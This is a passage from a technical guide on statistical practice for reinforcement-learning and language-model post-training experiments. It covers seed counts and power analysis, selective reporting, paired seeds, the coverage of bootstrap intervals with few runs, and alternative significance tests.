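Henderson and colleagues suggested power analysis instead of recommending a fixed number of runs. For the basic calculation, suppose both algorithms' scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each algorithm gets $n$ runs. Each mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ and standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

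A two-sided test at 5% finds a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true difference $\Delta$. For it to clear the threshold 80% of the time, $\Delta$ must lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations with a probability of 80%. Therefore

$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

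Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. If the two algorithms have different standard deviations, $\sigma^2$ is the average of their variances.

The number of seeds needed varies widely between games in the table of Atari scores for HTS-RL and A2C. If the ± values are standard deviations, this formula gives three runs per algorithm for Star Gunner, 11 for Bank Heist and about 290 for Krull, where the gap is 177 points. Liu and colleagues used five runs for every game.

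For the comparison of the two DDPG versions, the formula gives 12 runs. Colas and colleagues calculated that a test with five runs would miss a difference of 1,382 points 51% of the time and that one with ten would miss it 19% of the time, so they chose ten. Their figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for a lead by the algorithm the experimenter expected to win. For a two-sided test, the same method gives miss rates of about 68% with five runs and 31% with ten. A one-sided test is legitimate if the experimenter fixes the direction before seeing any results, but few experimenters do so when comparing algorithms.

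The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples, because it uses the normal distribution instead of Student's t. An exact calculation for the DDPG example gives 13 runs instead of 12. Simulations in the 2019 guide show the power of Welch's test directly, for normally distributed scores with equal spread:

| Effect size | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 30 runs | Runs for 80% power, by the formula |
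|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% | 19% | 34% | 48% | 63 |
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 55% | 86% | 97% | 16 |
| 2 | 37% | 77% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 4 |

Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. With five runs per algorithm and a typical spread, a gap must exceed 1.46 standard deviations to be significant. If the true gap is 1 standard deviation, a published result will usually overstate it by at least 46%, and an experimenter who uses the published gap as $\Delta$ to plan the next study will choose too few runs.

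### Why a small pilot misleads

The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, which experimenters usually estimate from a pilot study. Five runs are too few for a reliable estimate. With normally distributed scores, a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation 59% of the time, and one time in six the estimate is less than 60% of the true value. The required number of runs is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so an estimate at 60% of the true value leads to only 36% of the runs needed.

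Suppose a pilot study understates both algorithms' standard deviations by 40%. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a one-sided test needs 17 runs per algorithm for an effect size of 0.9, but an experimenter relying on such a pilot would choose seven. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation requires. Many researchers could not do that many runs, and 20 per algorithm are often enough for the comparison itself.

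The difference observed in the pilot is also a doubtful choice for $\Delta$. Experimenters tend to follow up pilots in which their method did well, so that difference is probably too large. It is safer to set $\Delta$ in advance to the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the calculation then gives 60 runs and the budget covers only ten, the experimenter knows before starting that a null result will be weak evidence against a difference of that size.

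Adding runs until the result becomes significant raises the false-positive rate. Testing after five runs per algorithm, then adding five more and retesting if the result isn't significant, gives a false positive about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Each further test raises the rate again.

### Checks on real training runs

Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3 on Half-Cheetah 192 times each, for 2 million steps per run, and SAC's mean score was 0.93 standard deviations higher. They estimated that detecting this difference with 80% power requires 10 to 15 runs per algorithm. That looks low, because the formula gives 19, and in their simulations ten runs had only 55% power for a slightly larger effect. With five runs each, a test would detect SAC's lead about a quarter of the time, and TD3 would have the higher mean in about 7% of experiments.

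The same three researchers had earlier checked whether 20 runs were enough for their comparison of GEP-PG with DDPG. They trained plain DDPG 40 times on each task, drew 1,000 random sets of 20 runs, and tested for differences. They found differences in at most about 5% of the sets, and in none for most combinations of test and metric. These results suggest that false positives are rare with 20 runs, but they don't measure power. GEP-PG led DDPG with noise on the weights by 780 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. If the true lead is that large, a repeat with 20 new runs of each algorithm would find it significant only about two times in three.

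Runs in CRAX's simulator take little compute, so Tomilin and colleagues could check more broadly, training eight algorithms on all eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The half-width of the 95% interval, averaged over tasks, algorithms, rewards and safety costs, was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They concluded that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and used ten.

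That conclusion is more useful for getting a rough idea of each score than for ranking algorithms. An interval based on the t-distribution still shrinks by more than 60% between five and 20 runs. With ten seeds, the half-width also varied by task, from about 5% of the mean on the easiest to about 30% on the hardest. If these are t-intervals, the standard deviations are about 7% and 42% of the mean. By the formula, detecting a 20% difference between two algorithms would then take two runs on an easy task and about 70 on a hard one.

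On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was *wider* with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and the other 17 varied more. With three normally distributed runs, the sample standard deviation is less than half the true value 22% of the time, and a reader can't tell from the interval when this has happened. Three runs are even less likely to reveal spread that comes from occasional failures, as in Patterson and colleagues' PuddleWorld example. If 5% of runs fail, 86% of three-run samples contain no failures.

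### Training language models

Running many seeds is harder in the *post-training* of language models, where a model that has already learned from large amounts of text is trained further. For instance, it may receive a reward for each correct answer to a maths problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

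The guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the seed formula to such runs. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Verma concludes that most small gains in the field, including many of the guide's own, rest on too few runs.

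Many papers still use only one run. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) answers "No" on statistical significance in its publication checklist because the budget did not allow several seeds for any configuration. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) takes its main results from a single seed, 42, and adds a three-seed check for two of its models. Papers that repeat their training usually do three runs, as in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), *QLPO* (2026), *MLToolBench* (2026), *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) and *DAGent* (2026). *SD-Search* (2026) used five. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one supervised fine-tuning configuration three times to measure its spread.

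Most of them found much less variation than Verma assumes:

| Work | The model learns to | Runs | Standard deviation, points | Runs for a 2-point gain, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | solve maths problems | 3 | 0.4–0.6 | 2 |
| *QLPO* | reason in fewer words | 3 | 0.4–0.7 | 2 |
| *SD-Search* | answer questions with a search engine | 5 | 0.8 | 3 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | write programs | 3 | 0.2–1.0 | 4 |
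| *MLToolBench* | develop machine-learning programs | 3 | 0.6–1.0 | 4 |
| *DAGent* | research questions | 3 | below 1.6 | 11 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | reason in Greek | 3 | 4.4 | 76 |
| Verma | several tasks | – | 5 | 99 |

(The last column uses the largest standard deviation in each row. Where it gives fewer than about five runs, the true requirement is one or two higher.)

The spread is small partly because these runs have so much in common. A robot-control agent usually starts from random weights, which were a large source of variation in the Breakout experiments. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to find buttons and other elements on a computer screen, started all three of its runs from the same checkpoint. The seed determined only which 8,000 prompts were drawn from the training set, their order, and the sampling of the model's answers. The three runs ended within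 0.9 points of each other on every test set. By contrast, in *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained agents on recorded data for simulated mazes and object handling, and success rates had a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points across the five seeds of a configuration.

Averaging over benchmarks also reduces the spread. *The Illusion of Diversity* averages six benchmarks and *QLPO* five, so the spread they report would probably be larger on any single benchmark. In *PRIOR*, the more variable start had a standard deviation of 1.08 points overall but 3.36 on one set of questions about charts.

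These low figures are very uncertain, however. With three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. If a paper measures a standard deviation of 0.5 points from three runs, the true value could still be 3, and a 2-point gain would then need 36 runs instead of two. *SD-Search* (2026) calls five seeds a modest sample, and *DyJR* (2026) says that three give only a limited estimate of the variability. Neither paper claims statistical significance for its repeated runs.

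*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a less fortunate set of three runs, which differed by up to 7.7 points because one scored about 8 points lower than the others. That spread was larger than the effect of every change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. The paper estimates that, at 90% power, detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, takes about 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point effect takes about 40. At 80% power, these would take 8 and 30 runs per arm.

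Three runs are still enough for some results. *MLToolBench* reports a success rate of 68.7% for its method and 47.9% for training on outcomes alone. The 20.8-point gap is at least 20 times either standard deviation, so no plausible number of further seeds would reverse it. *QLPO* claims shorter answers but not higher accuracy, and its three runs are enough to support that claim. On its 7-billion-parameter model, the method shortened answers by 27%, or 2.6 standard deviations. Its accuracy was 69.0% against 68.7% for GRPO, and confirming a difference of that size would take about 36 runs per method.

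Testing can also add to the spread between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested each of nine finished models 20 times, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems worth 3.3 points each. Sampling many answers per problem reduces this noise and takes much less compute than another training run.

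The number of runs needed is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so a smaller $\sigma$ reduces it sharply. Verma found that training with weights stored in a 4-bit format had about a third of the usual spread, which lowered the requirement from 56 runs to about 6. This reduction applies only to conclusions about 4-bit training, and an estimate of the spread from few runs could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

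### Reporting only the best runs

Every calculation so far assumes that the experimenter reports all the runs, but the papers that Henderson and colleagues criticised reported only the top few. If an experimenter makes ten runs and publishes the best five, the mean of those five will be about 0.74 standard deviations too high, which is most of the difference between SAC and TD3. Their spread will also be only about 60% of the real one, which makes the confidence interval too narrow.

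Colas and colleagues say in a footnote of the 2019 guide that the random seed is not a hyperparameter (a setting that the experimenter chooses before training). They therefore reject the argument, sometimes made, that choosing the best seed is a kind of tuning, like choosing a learning rate. A lucky seed will not help on another task or after a small change to the code, whereas a good learning rate will probably help the next user too. Risky uses of seeds also occur in language processing research. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) found them in 48 of the 85 papers it examined, and half of those 48 relied on a single fixed seed.

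A milder form of selection, using the best seed for the main result, is difficult to detect. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a variant of GRPO called Cue-GRPO raised pass@256, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The gain was 4.4 points with seed 42, which supplied the main result, and 3.4 and 2.3 points with the two other seeds. The main run of *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model on Sudoku puzzles, also had the highest total score of its three runs. Neither case is evidence of cherry-picking, because the first of three seeds will be the best a third of the time by luck. But the mean of all three seeds, which is 3.4 points for Cue-GRPO, is a better estimate of what to expect.

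Automated research makes the problem more pressing, since a program that tries hundreds of ideas once each will find some lucky runs. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that designs and tests spacecraft controllers. The agent ranks ideas by single runs, then trains the winner again with new seeds and reports the mean of the new runs as the headline result. This removes the luck that made the idea win, just as fresh evaluation episodes remove the luck from the score of a run's best checkpoint. The agent also discards any repeat whose best training loss is more than twice that of the original run, to exclude runs that were short of computing resources. That rule could reintroduce selection bias, because a run may also have a high loss when the method itself fails.

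### Giving both algorithms the same seeds

Experimenters often run both algorithms with the same list of seeds and compare them pair by pair. This can save many runs if a seed that is good for one algorithm is also good for the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the condition. If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the scores of the two algorithms under the same seed, the variance of the estimated difference is

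$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{paired}}) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{independent}}) - \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0).$$

When both algorithms have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference in mean scores is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. The number of runs in the seed formula is therefore multiplied by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 100 runs per algorithm to 10.

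Sharma found correlations of that order in a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a government learns to set taxes. The experiment compared governments with and without the option of a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds, and the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one objective, the basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widens the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which doesn't rule out an increase. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few types of tax policy the government settles on, and that the basic income then makes only local changes to that policy.

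Giving two runs the same seed does not guarantee such a correlation. Two algorithms that start with the same random numbers soon take different actions, see different data and use later random numbers for different purposes, so the runs may end up with little in common besides the seed. Colas and colleagues therefore treat runs of different reinforcement-learning algorithms as unpaired. Pairing is more likely to help in language-model training, where a shared checkpoint and prompt order affect both runs throughout.

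Pairing runs by seed worked well in *The Illusion of Diversity*, which trained GRPO and a variant with the same three seeds. On the smaller of two models, the variant beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, although each method's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across seeds. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.98 between the two methods' scores. The paired 95% interval for the gain is 2.2 ± 0.4 points, compared with about ± 1.2 for independent runs.

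Pairing runs by seed can reduce or increase the variance of the difference between two methods, and the six runs of GRPO and Cue-GRPO, three seeds each, show both effects. On pass@256, the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.97 across seeds. A paired test gives p = 0.03, while Welch's test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.2, so the evidence for a gain depends on the pairing. On pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, the differences are −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points. Here the scores are negatively correlated, and pairing increases the variance of the difference by about 65%. With three seeds, such a negative correlation is probably chance. An experimenter has to choose between the tests before seeing the results, because one who chose afterwards could pick the test with the more favorable result each time.

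Pairing can widen the confidence interval when the correlation is zero, because a paired analysis has only $n-1$ degrees of freedom instead of up to $2n-2$. Sharma's claim that pairing has no downside in that case is therefore true of the variance but not quite of the interval. With three seeds, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.776 to 4.303, and pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58. This threshold falls to about 0.31 with five seeds and 0.14 with ten. Negative correlations widen the paired interval further.

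Papers that compare two methods on three paired seeds often stress that the new method won every time. If the methods are equally good, the new one will still win all three pairs one time in eight, and one or the other will do so one time in four. Counting each benchmark as a separate comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *LIFE-VLR* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, reports improvements in 25 of 27 comparisons, but these come from only three pairs of training runs, each scored on nine benchmarks. Both exceptions occurred with seed 44. A run that turns out well can raise the scores on all nine benchmarks together, so the 27 comparisons are far from independent.

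## Bootstrapped confidence intervals from a few runs

Papers that train each algorithm only three or five times often use a bootstrap to report uncertainty. The bootstrap doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) repeats the common advice that bootstrap intervals are often more robust than those based on Student's t-distribution. With few runs, however, the usual bootstrap intervals are too narrow. A "95%" interval from three runs contains the true mean only about 75% of the time.

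### Resampling step by step

Suppose an algorithm has $N$ runs with mean score $\bar{x}$. To bootstrap a 95% interval for the true mean, the experimenter

1. draws $N$ scores at random from the observed ones, with replacement, so that some may appear several times and others not at all;
2. calculates the mean of this resample;
3. repeats both steps many times, typically 10,000;
4. sorts the resampled means and finds the values $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

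The *percentile interval* extends from $q_{\text{low}}$ to $q_{\text{high}}$. The *pivotal interval* is its mirror image around the observed mean:

$$\left[\,2\bar{x} - q_{\text{high}},\;\; 2\bar{x} - q_{\text{low}}\,\right].$$

The reason for the reflection is that resampled means should vary around $\bar{x}$ much as $\bar{x}$ varies around the true mean. If a resampled mean can easily be 30 points above $\bar{x}$, then $\bar{x}$ can easily be 30 points above the true mean, so the true mean may be 30 points below $\bar{x}$.

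To compare two algorithms, the experimenter resamples each algorithm's runs separately, subtracts one resampled mean from the other, and forms either interval from the differences. If zero lies outside it, the test declares a significant difference. (If the runs are paired by seed, the experimenter resamples the differences within pairs instead.)

The percentile and pivotal intervals agree when the resampled means are symmetric around $\bar{x}$, but they can differ a lot otherwise. Suppose four of five football agents score 1, the maximum, and the fifth scores 0. The mean is 0.8, and the percentile interval is 0.4 to 1.0. The pivotal interval is 0.6 to 1.2, although no agent can average more than 1. If all five agents score 1, every resample is identical and both intervals have zero width.

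### Three runs have only 27 resamples

With three runs there is no need for random draws, because three scores give only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely resamples. For runs that score 10, 20 and 60, with a mean of 30, they are:

| Scores in the resample | Mean | Number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 20 | 13.3 | 3 |
| 10, 20, 20 | 16.7 | 3 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 20.0 | 1 |
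| 10, 10, 60 | 26.7 | 3 |
| 10, 20, 60 | 30.0 | 6 |
| 20, 20, 60 | 33.3 | 3 |
| 10, 60, 60 | 43.3 | 3 |
| 20, 60, 60 | 46.7 | 3 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 60.0 | 1 |

The lowest mean, 10, has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. The percentile method starts the interval at the 2.5th percentile, which falls within that 3.7%, so the interval starts at 10. It ends at 60 for the same reason. With three runs, the "95%" percentile interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest.

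The range of the three runs misses the true mean only if all three fall on the same side of it. For any continuous symmetric distribution, each run is equally likely to fall on either side, so all three fall below the mean with probability 1/8 and above it with probability 1/8. The interval therefore contains the true mean 75% of the time and misses it 25% of the time, five times as often as a 95% interval should.

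The pivotal interval for these runs is 0 to 50, which leaves out the best score. Its coverage is also 75% for normally distributed scores. The Student's t interval is −36 to 96, which is too wide to be very useful, but three such runs can't justify a much narrower one.

### Why five runs still give too narrow an interval

Five runs can be resampled in 3,125 ways, so the most extreme resamples are rare enough that the percentile method cuts them off. The interval is still too narrow, for two reasons.

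The resampling treats the five observed scores as if they were the whole population. The variance of a complete population of five is the sum of squared deviations divided by 5, but to estimate the variance of a larger population from five scores, we have to divide by 4. If $s$ is the sample standard deviation, the resampled means therefore have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{5}}\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.89\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}},$$

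which is 11% below the usual standard error.

The multiplier is also too small. The resampled means are roughly normally distributed, so about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their center. For five runs, Student's t uses 2.78 because $s$ is a poor estimate and may be far too low. The bootstrap doesn't correct for this. Its interval extends about 1.96 × 0.89 = 1.75 standard errors on either side of the mean, whereas a correct interval for normal data extends 2.78. The bootstrap interval is therefore 37% too narrow and contains the true mean roughly 85% of the time.

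The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

| Runs | Standard errors on each side, bootstrap | Standard errors on each side, Student's t | Approximate coverage of the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.60 | 4.30 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 1.91 | 2.09 | 93% |
| 50 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 94% |

With five runs, even the range from the lowest score to the highest does better. If the distribution is symmetric, this range misses the mean only when all five runs fall on the same side of it, which happens 2 times in 32, so its coverage is 94%.

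Drawing more resamples doesn't improve the interval's coverage. An experimenter could list all 3,125 resamples of five runs and obtain the exact bootstrap interval, which would have the same 85% coverage. Drawing 10,000 at random approximates that interval with little computational error. The share of resampled means below the true 2.5% cut-off varies by only about 0.16 percentage points from one set of 10,000 draws to the next. More draws would reduce this error further, but not the larger uncertainty that comes from training only five agents.

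*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) calls it "backward" that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones. It finds that the t-interval is more accurate than the bootstrap percentile interval for samples of up to 34, even when the population is exponential and so strongly skewed. One remedy it describes is to cut off less than 2.5% of the bootstrap distribution at each end. For five runs, matching the width of the t-interval would mean cutting off about 0.1% at each end, which leaves almost the full range of the scores.

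### Two published sets of intervals

*High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* uses Facebook's Bootstrapped software to calculate confidence intervals from five runs, with 10,000 resamples. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they used the percentile or the pivotal form, but both forms have the problem described above. A t-interval from the same runs would be nearly 60% wider.

This could change whether some of the Atari leads are distinguishable from zero. If the undefined ± in the final-time table is a standard deviation, HTS-RL's lead of 167 points over A2C in Bank Heist has a standard error of 87. A bootstrap interval for the lead would be about 15 to 319, which excludes zero, while Welch's method gives −41 to 375, which includes it. Ms. Pac-Man is similar. The leads in Beam Rider, Frostbite and Star Gunner are large enough that both intervals exclude zero.

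Henderson and colleagues published bootstrap intervals from five runs, using 10,000 resamples and the pivotal form. For DDPG on HalfCheetah, the interval was 3,664 to 6,574, with a mean of 5,037. Widening it to the length of a t-interval gives roughly 2,700 to 7,300. On Hopper, a one-legged runner, the difference between DDPG and PPO is not significant at the 5% level, even though DDPG's interval (607 to 2,370) lies entirely below PPO's (2,589 to 2,847). Henderson and colleagues' t-test gives p = 0.07, and Welch's test, which allows for DDPG's much larger spread, would give about 0.10.

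Their results for Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, also show how the pivotal form can contradict itself. They compared DDPG with ACKTR, another algorithm, by bootstrapping the percentage difference between the means:

| Comparison on Swimmer | Estimate | Published interval | Percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG relative to ACKTR | −36% | −61% to −7% | −66% to −12% |
| ACKTR relative to DDPG | +57% | −81% to +101% | +14% to +196% |

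Both rows use the same ten runs, but the published interval excludes zero in one direction of the comparison and includes it in the other. The last column gives percentile intervals, obtained by reflecting the published limits around the estimate. These agree with each other, since a score 66% lower in one direction is 194% higher in the other. Percentage gains have no upper limit, so their resampled distribution has a long upper tail, which the pivotal method moves to the lower side. An experimenter can avoid the contradiction by bootstrapping the difference in points, although with five runs either form would still be too narrow.

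### How often the bootstrap gives a false alarm

In 2018, Colas and colleagues measured the false positive rate of the bootstrap test on real training runs. For each group size, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG on Half-Cheetah and compared them as if they came from different algorithms. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of 5%, while the rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%.

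Theory predicts a similar false positive rate, about 12%, for a test with a threshold of 1.75 standard errors and five runs per algorithm, if scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

The bootstrap's lower threshold also explains why it disagreed with Welch's test (p = 0.10) in Colas and colleagues' five-run comparison of two versions of DDPG. The bootstrap interval for one version's lead over the other was 795 to 2,692 points, which excludes zero. (The published means and standard deviations suggest a lower limit nearer 80, which would still exclude it.) Both tests found a difference with ten runs of each version, so the bootstrap was right in this case.

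Simulations in Colas and colleagues' 2019 guide show that the bootstrap's extra sensitivity can be misleading. When the true difference was half a standard deviation, the bootstrap test detected it in 30% of experiments with two runs per algorithm, 23% with three and 21% with five. A sound test doesn't become less powerful with more data. Most of the detections with two runs were accidents of small samples, which became rarer as the estimates improved. With Welch's test, the detection rate rose with the number of runs, from 2% to 9%.

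In 2018 Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs per algorithm. In 2019 they raised this minimum to 50. For normal scores, the threshold calculation gives a false positive rate of about 8% with ten runs, 6% with 20 and 5.5% with 50. A minimum of 20 therefore seems reasonable for roughly normal scores, and 50 is cautious. Both minimums rule out bootstrap tests with three or five runs.

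### Welch's test, permutations and ranks

Welch's t-test is the best default for comparing two means, but it too has weaknesses. In the simulations, its false positive rate was somewhat above 5% with fewer than ten runs when an algorithm's scores had two peaks. Unequal spread had little effect on the rate when both sets of scores were normally distributed. When both were strongly skewed and one had twice the spread, the rate was about 7%, even with 50 runs. The 10% rate in the previous section came from comparing normally distributed scores with skewed scores that had twice the spread.

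A *permutation test* replaces the t-distribution with shuffled labels. If the two algorithms are equivalent, it doesn't matter which algorithm's label each score has. The experimenter shuffles the labels in every possible way, or in many random ways, and recomputes the gap between the means each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose one algorithm scores 10, 20 and 60 and the other scores 70, 80 and 90. There are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, and only the observed division and the same division with the algorithms swapped give a gap this large. The p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs each. With four runs each there are 70 divisions and the lowest p-value is 0.029, so a result can be significant at the 5% level.

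A permutation test that counts ties correctly can be used with four or more runs. Colas and colleagues advise against using one with fewer than ten because theirs gave too many false positives with fewer than five. But their version declared differences significant in 12% of experiments with three runs and 30% with two, where a correct test can never find significance. Their code probably mishandled ties, since the observed division of the runs always ties with itself. With five runs, their test performed almost exactly like the ordinary t-test. A correct permutation test still assumes that equivalent algorithms have the same whole distribution of scores, and in the simulations its errors with skewed scores of unequal spread were similar to those of Welch's test.

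*Rank tests*, such as the Mann–Whitney test, ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so they can give a different answer from comparing means. Suppose algorithm A scores about 100 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, while B always scores 95. A beats B in nine out of ten random pairings, so with enough runs a rank test will favour A. But A's mean is only 90, so a t-test will favour B. A user may prefer A if they can discard failed runs, but will otherwise prefer B.

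This also explains why the Mann–Whitney test did badly when Colas and colleagues compared skewed scores with symmetric ones. They gave both distributions the same median and counted every rejection as a false positive. But even when the medians are equal, a random score from one distribution can have a better than even chance of exceeding a random score from the other, and the test detects this more reliably as the number of runs grows. With two-peaked scores of unequal spread, the test's false positive rate was above 10% at every sample size.

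Rank tests work well when both distributions have the same shape. For two equally skewed distributions half a standard deviation apart, with 30 runs each, the Mann–Whitney test detected the difference 80% of the time and Welch's test 54%. Welch's test did better when both distributions had two peaks and one had twice the spread of the other. Even with 100 runs each, the Mann–Whitney test detected a difference of that size 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Welch's test.

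| Test | Lowest usable number of runs per algorithm | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap interval | About 20 (2018 advice) or 50 (2019 advice) | Small samples of any shape |
| Welch's t-test | 2, with very little power | Strong skew; two peaks with fewer than ten runs |
| Permutation test | 4, if the code counts ties correctly | Skew combined with unequal spread |
| Mann–Whitney test | 4 | Different shapes or spreads, if the aim is to compare averages |

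Five runs are too few for any test to determine the shape of the score distribution. Researchers have to base their choice of method on earlier experiments with the same task, or on a plot of the individual scores, which at least shows obvious failures.

### Resampling episodes as if they were runs

A bootstrap can also go badly wrong if the experimenter resamples the wrong thing. Five runs with 100 evaluation episodes each give 500 returns, and it is easy to pass all 500 to the software. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) explains the error for experiments with $m$ seeds, $K$ environments per seed and $n$ episodes per environment. If the experimenter resamples all the episodes together, the variance of the mean comes out as

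$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{env}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{mKn}.$$

The differences between seeds should contribute $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/m$, since only $m$ agents were trained. The formula makes their contribution $Kn$ times too small.

In the first section's example, this mistake reduced the standard error from 46 points to 10. A "95%" interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true mean about a third of the time.

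A *hierarchical bootstrap* avoids this by resampling the seeds first and then the episodes within each chosen seed. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses one to compare FACTOR, a method for training language-model agents, with a rival method, SERL. Each of its 10,000 resamples draws three seeds from the three available (42, 43 and 1337), then test items within each. The procedure correctly treats training seeds as the main source of uncertainty, and the resulting intervals exclude zero in all three test environments.

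With three seeds, though, the problem of having only 27 resamples applies here too. If the test items added no noise, such an interval would exclude zero whenever all three seeds favoured the same method, which happens one time in four even if the methods are equally good. Noise from the test items widens the interval somewhat but doesn't make up for having so few seeds. *How Much, Then Where* acknowledges that coverage is only approximate and points instead to FACTOR's lead in all nine combinations of seed and environment, which is better evidence. If the nine comparisons are independent and the methods are equally good, FACTOR would lead in all nine only once in 512 experiments.

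### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two algorithms by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Henderson and colleagues do this when they call ACKTR's lead over DDPG on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, not significant "due to the overlapping confidence intervals". The t-test supports their conclusion (p = 0.33), but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

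Two means can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose both means come from many runs and have the same standard error $e$. Their intervals overlap until the means are $2 \times 1.96e = 3.92e$ apart. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,e$, so the difference is significant once the gap reaches $1.96 \times 1.41e = 2.77e$.

Bootstrap intervals from five runs are so narrow that this error partly cancels out. With equal spread, two intervals stop overlapping when the means differ by about 3.5 standard errors, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.04 in a t-test. The error doesn't cancel in this way when the spreads are very unequal, as they were for DDPG and PPO on Hopper. Calculating one interval for the difference is safer, and the difference is what the reader wants to know.

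### Shaded bands on learning curves

Shaded bands are as ambiguous as the sign ±. For the five drone runs from the first section, the possible bands differ greatly in how often they contain the true mean:

| Band | Half-width | Chance of containing the true mean, for normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.57 | 63% |
| "95%" bootstrap interval | about 1.00 | 85% |
| One standard deviation | 1.27 | 91% |
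| 95% t-interval | 1.58 | 95% |

Results look much more consistent when a paper shades one standard error than when it shades a t-interval, even if the runs are identical. The high figure for the standard deviation is a coincidence of having five runs. With 20 runs, a band of one standard deviation would be more than twice as wide as the t-interval.

Colas and colleagues recommend the standard deviation only when scores are roughly normally distributed. Otherwise, they suggest shading a range such as the 10th to the 90th percentile. With fewer than about ten runs, they consider drawing every learning curve along with the mean or median most informative.

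Even a correct confidence band is usually *pointwise*, meaning that the experimenter calculates a separate 95% interval at each checkpoint. The chance that the band contains the whole true curve is therefore below 95%. If errors at 20 checkpoints were independent, the chance that all 20 intervals were right would be $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. With 85% intervals it would be 4%. The real figures are higher because neighbouring checkpoints come from the same runs, so their errors tend to occur together. Still, a reader who searches a plot for where two bands separate is making many comparisons.

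Colas and colleagues describe a test for whole learning curves in which the experimenter decides in advance how many checkpoints must show a significant difference, for example 50 of the last 100. If the algorithms are equal and each test has a false positive rate $\alpha$, the expected number of false positives is $100\alpha$. The chance of getting 50 or more can't exceed $100\alpha/50 = 2\alpha$, however strongly the checkpoints are correlated. Testing each checkpoint at 2.5% therefore keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%, provided the individual tests are accurate.

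### Current practice with ten and fifty runs

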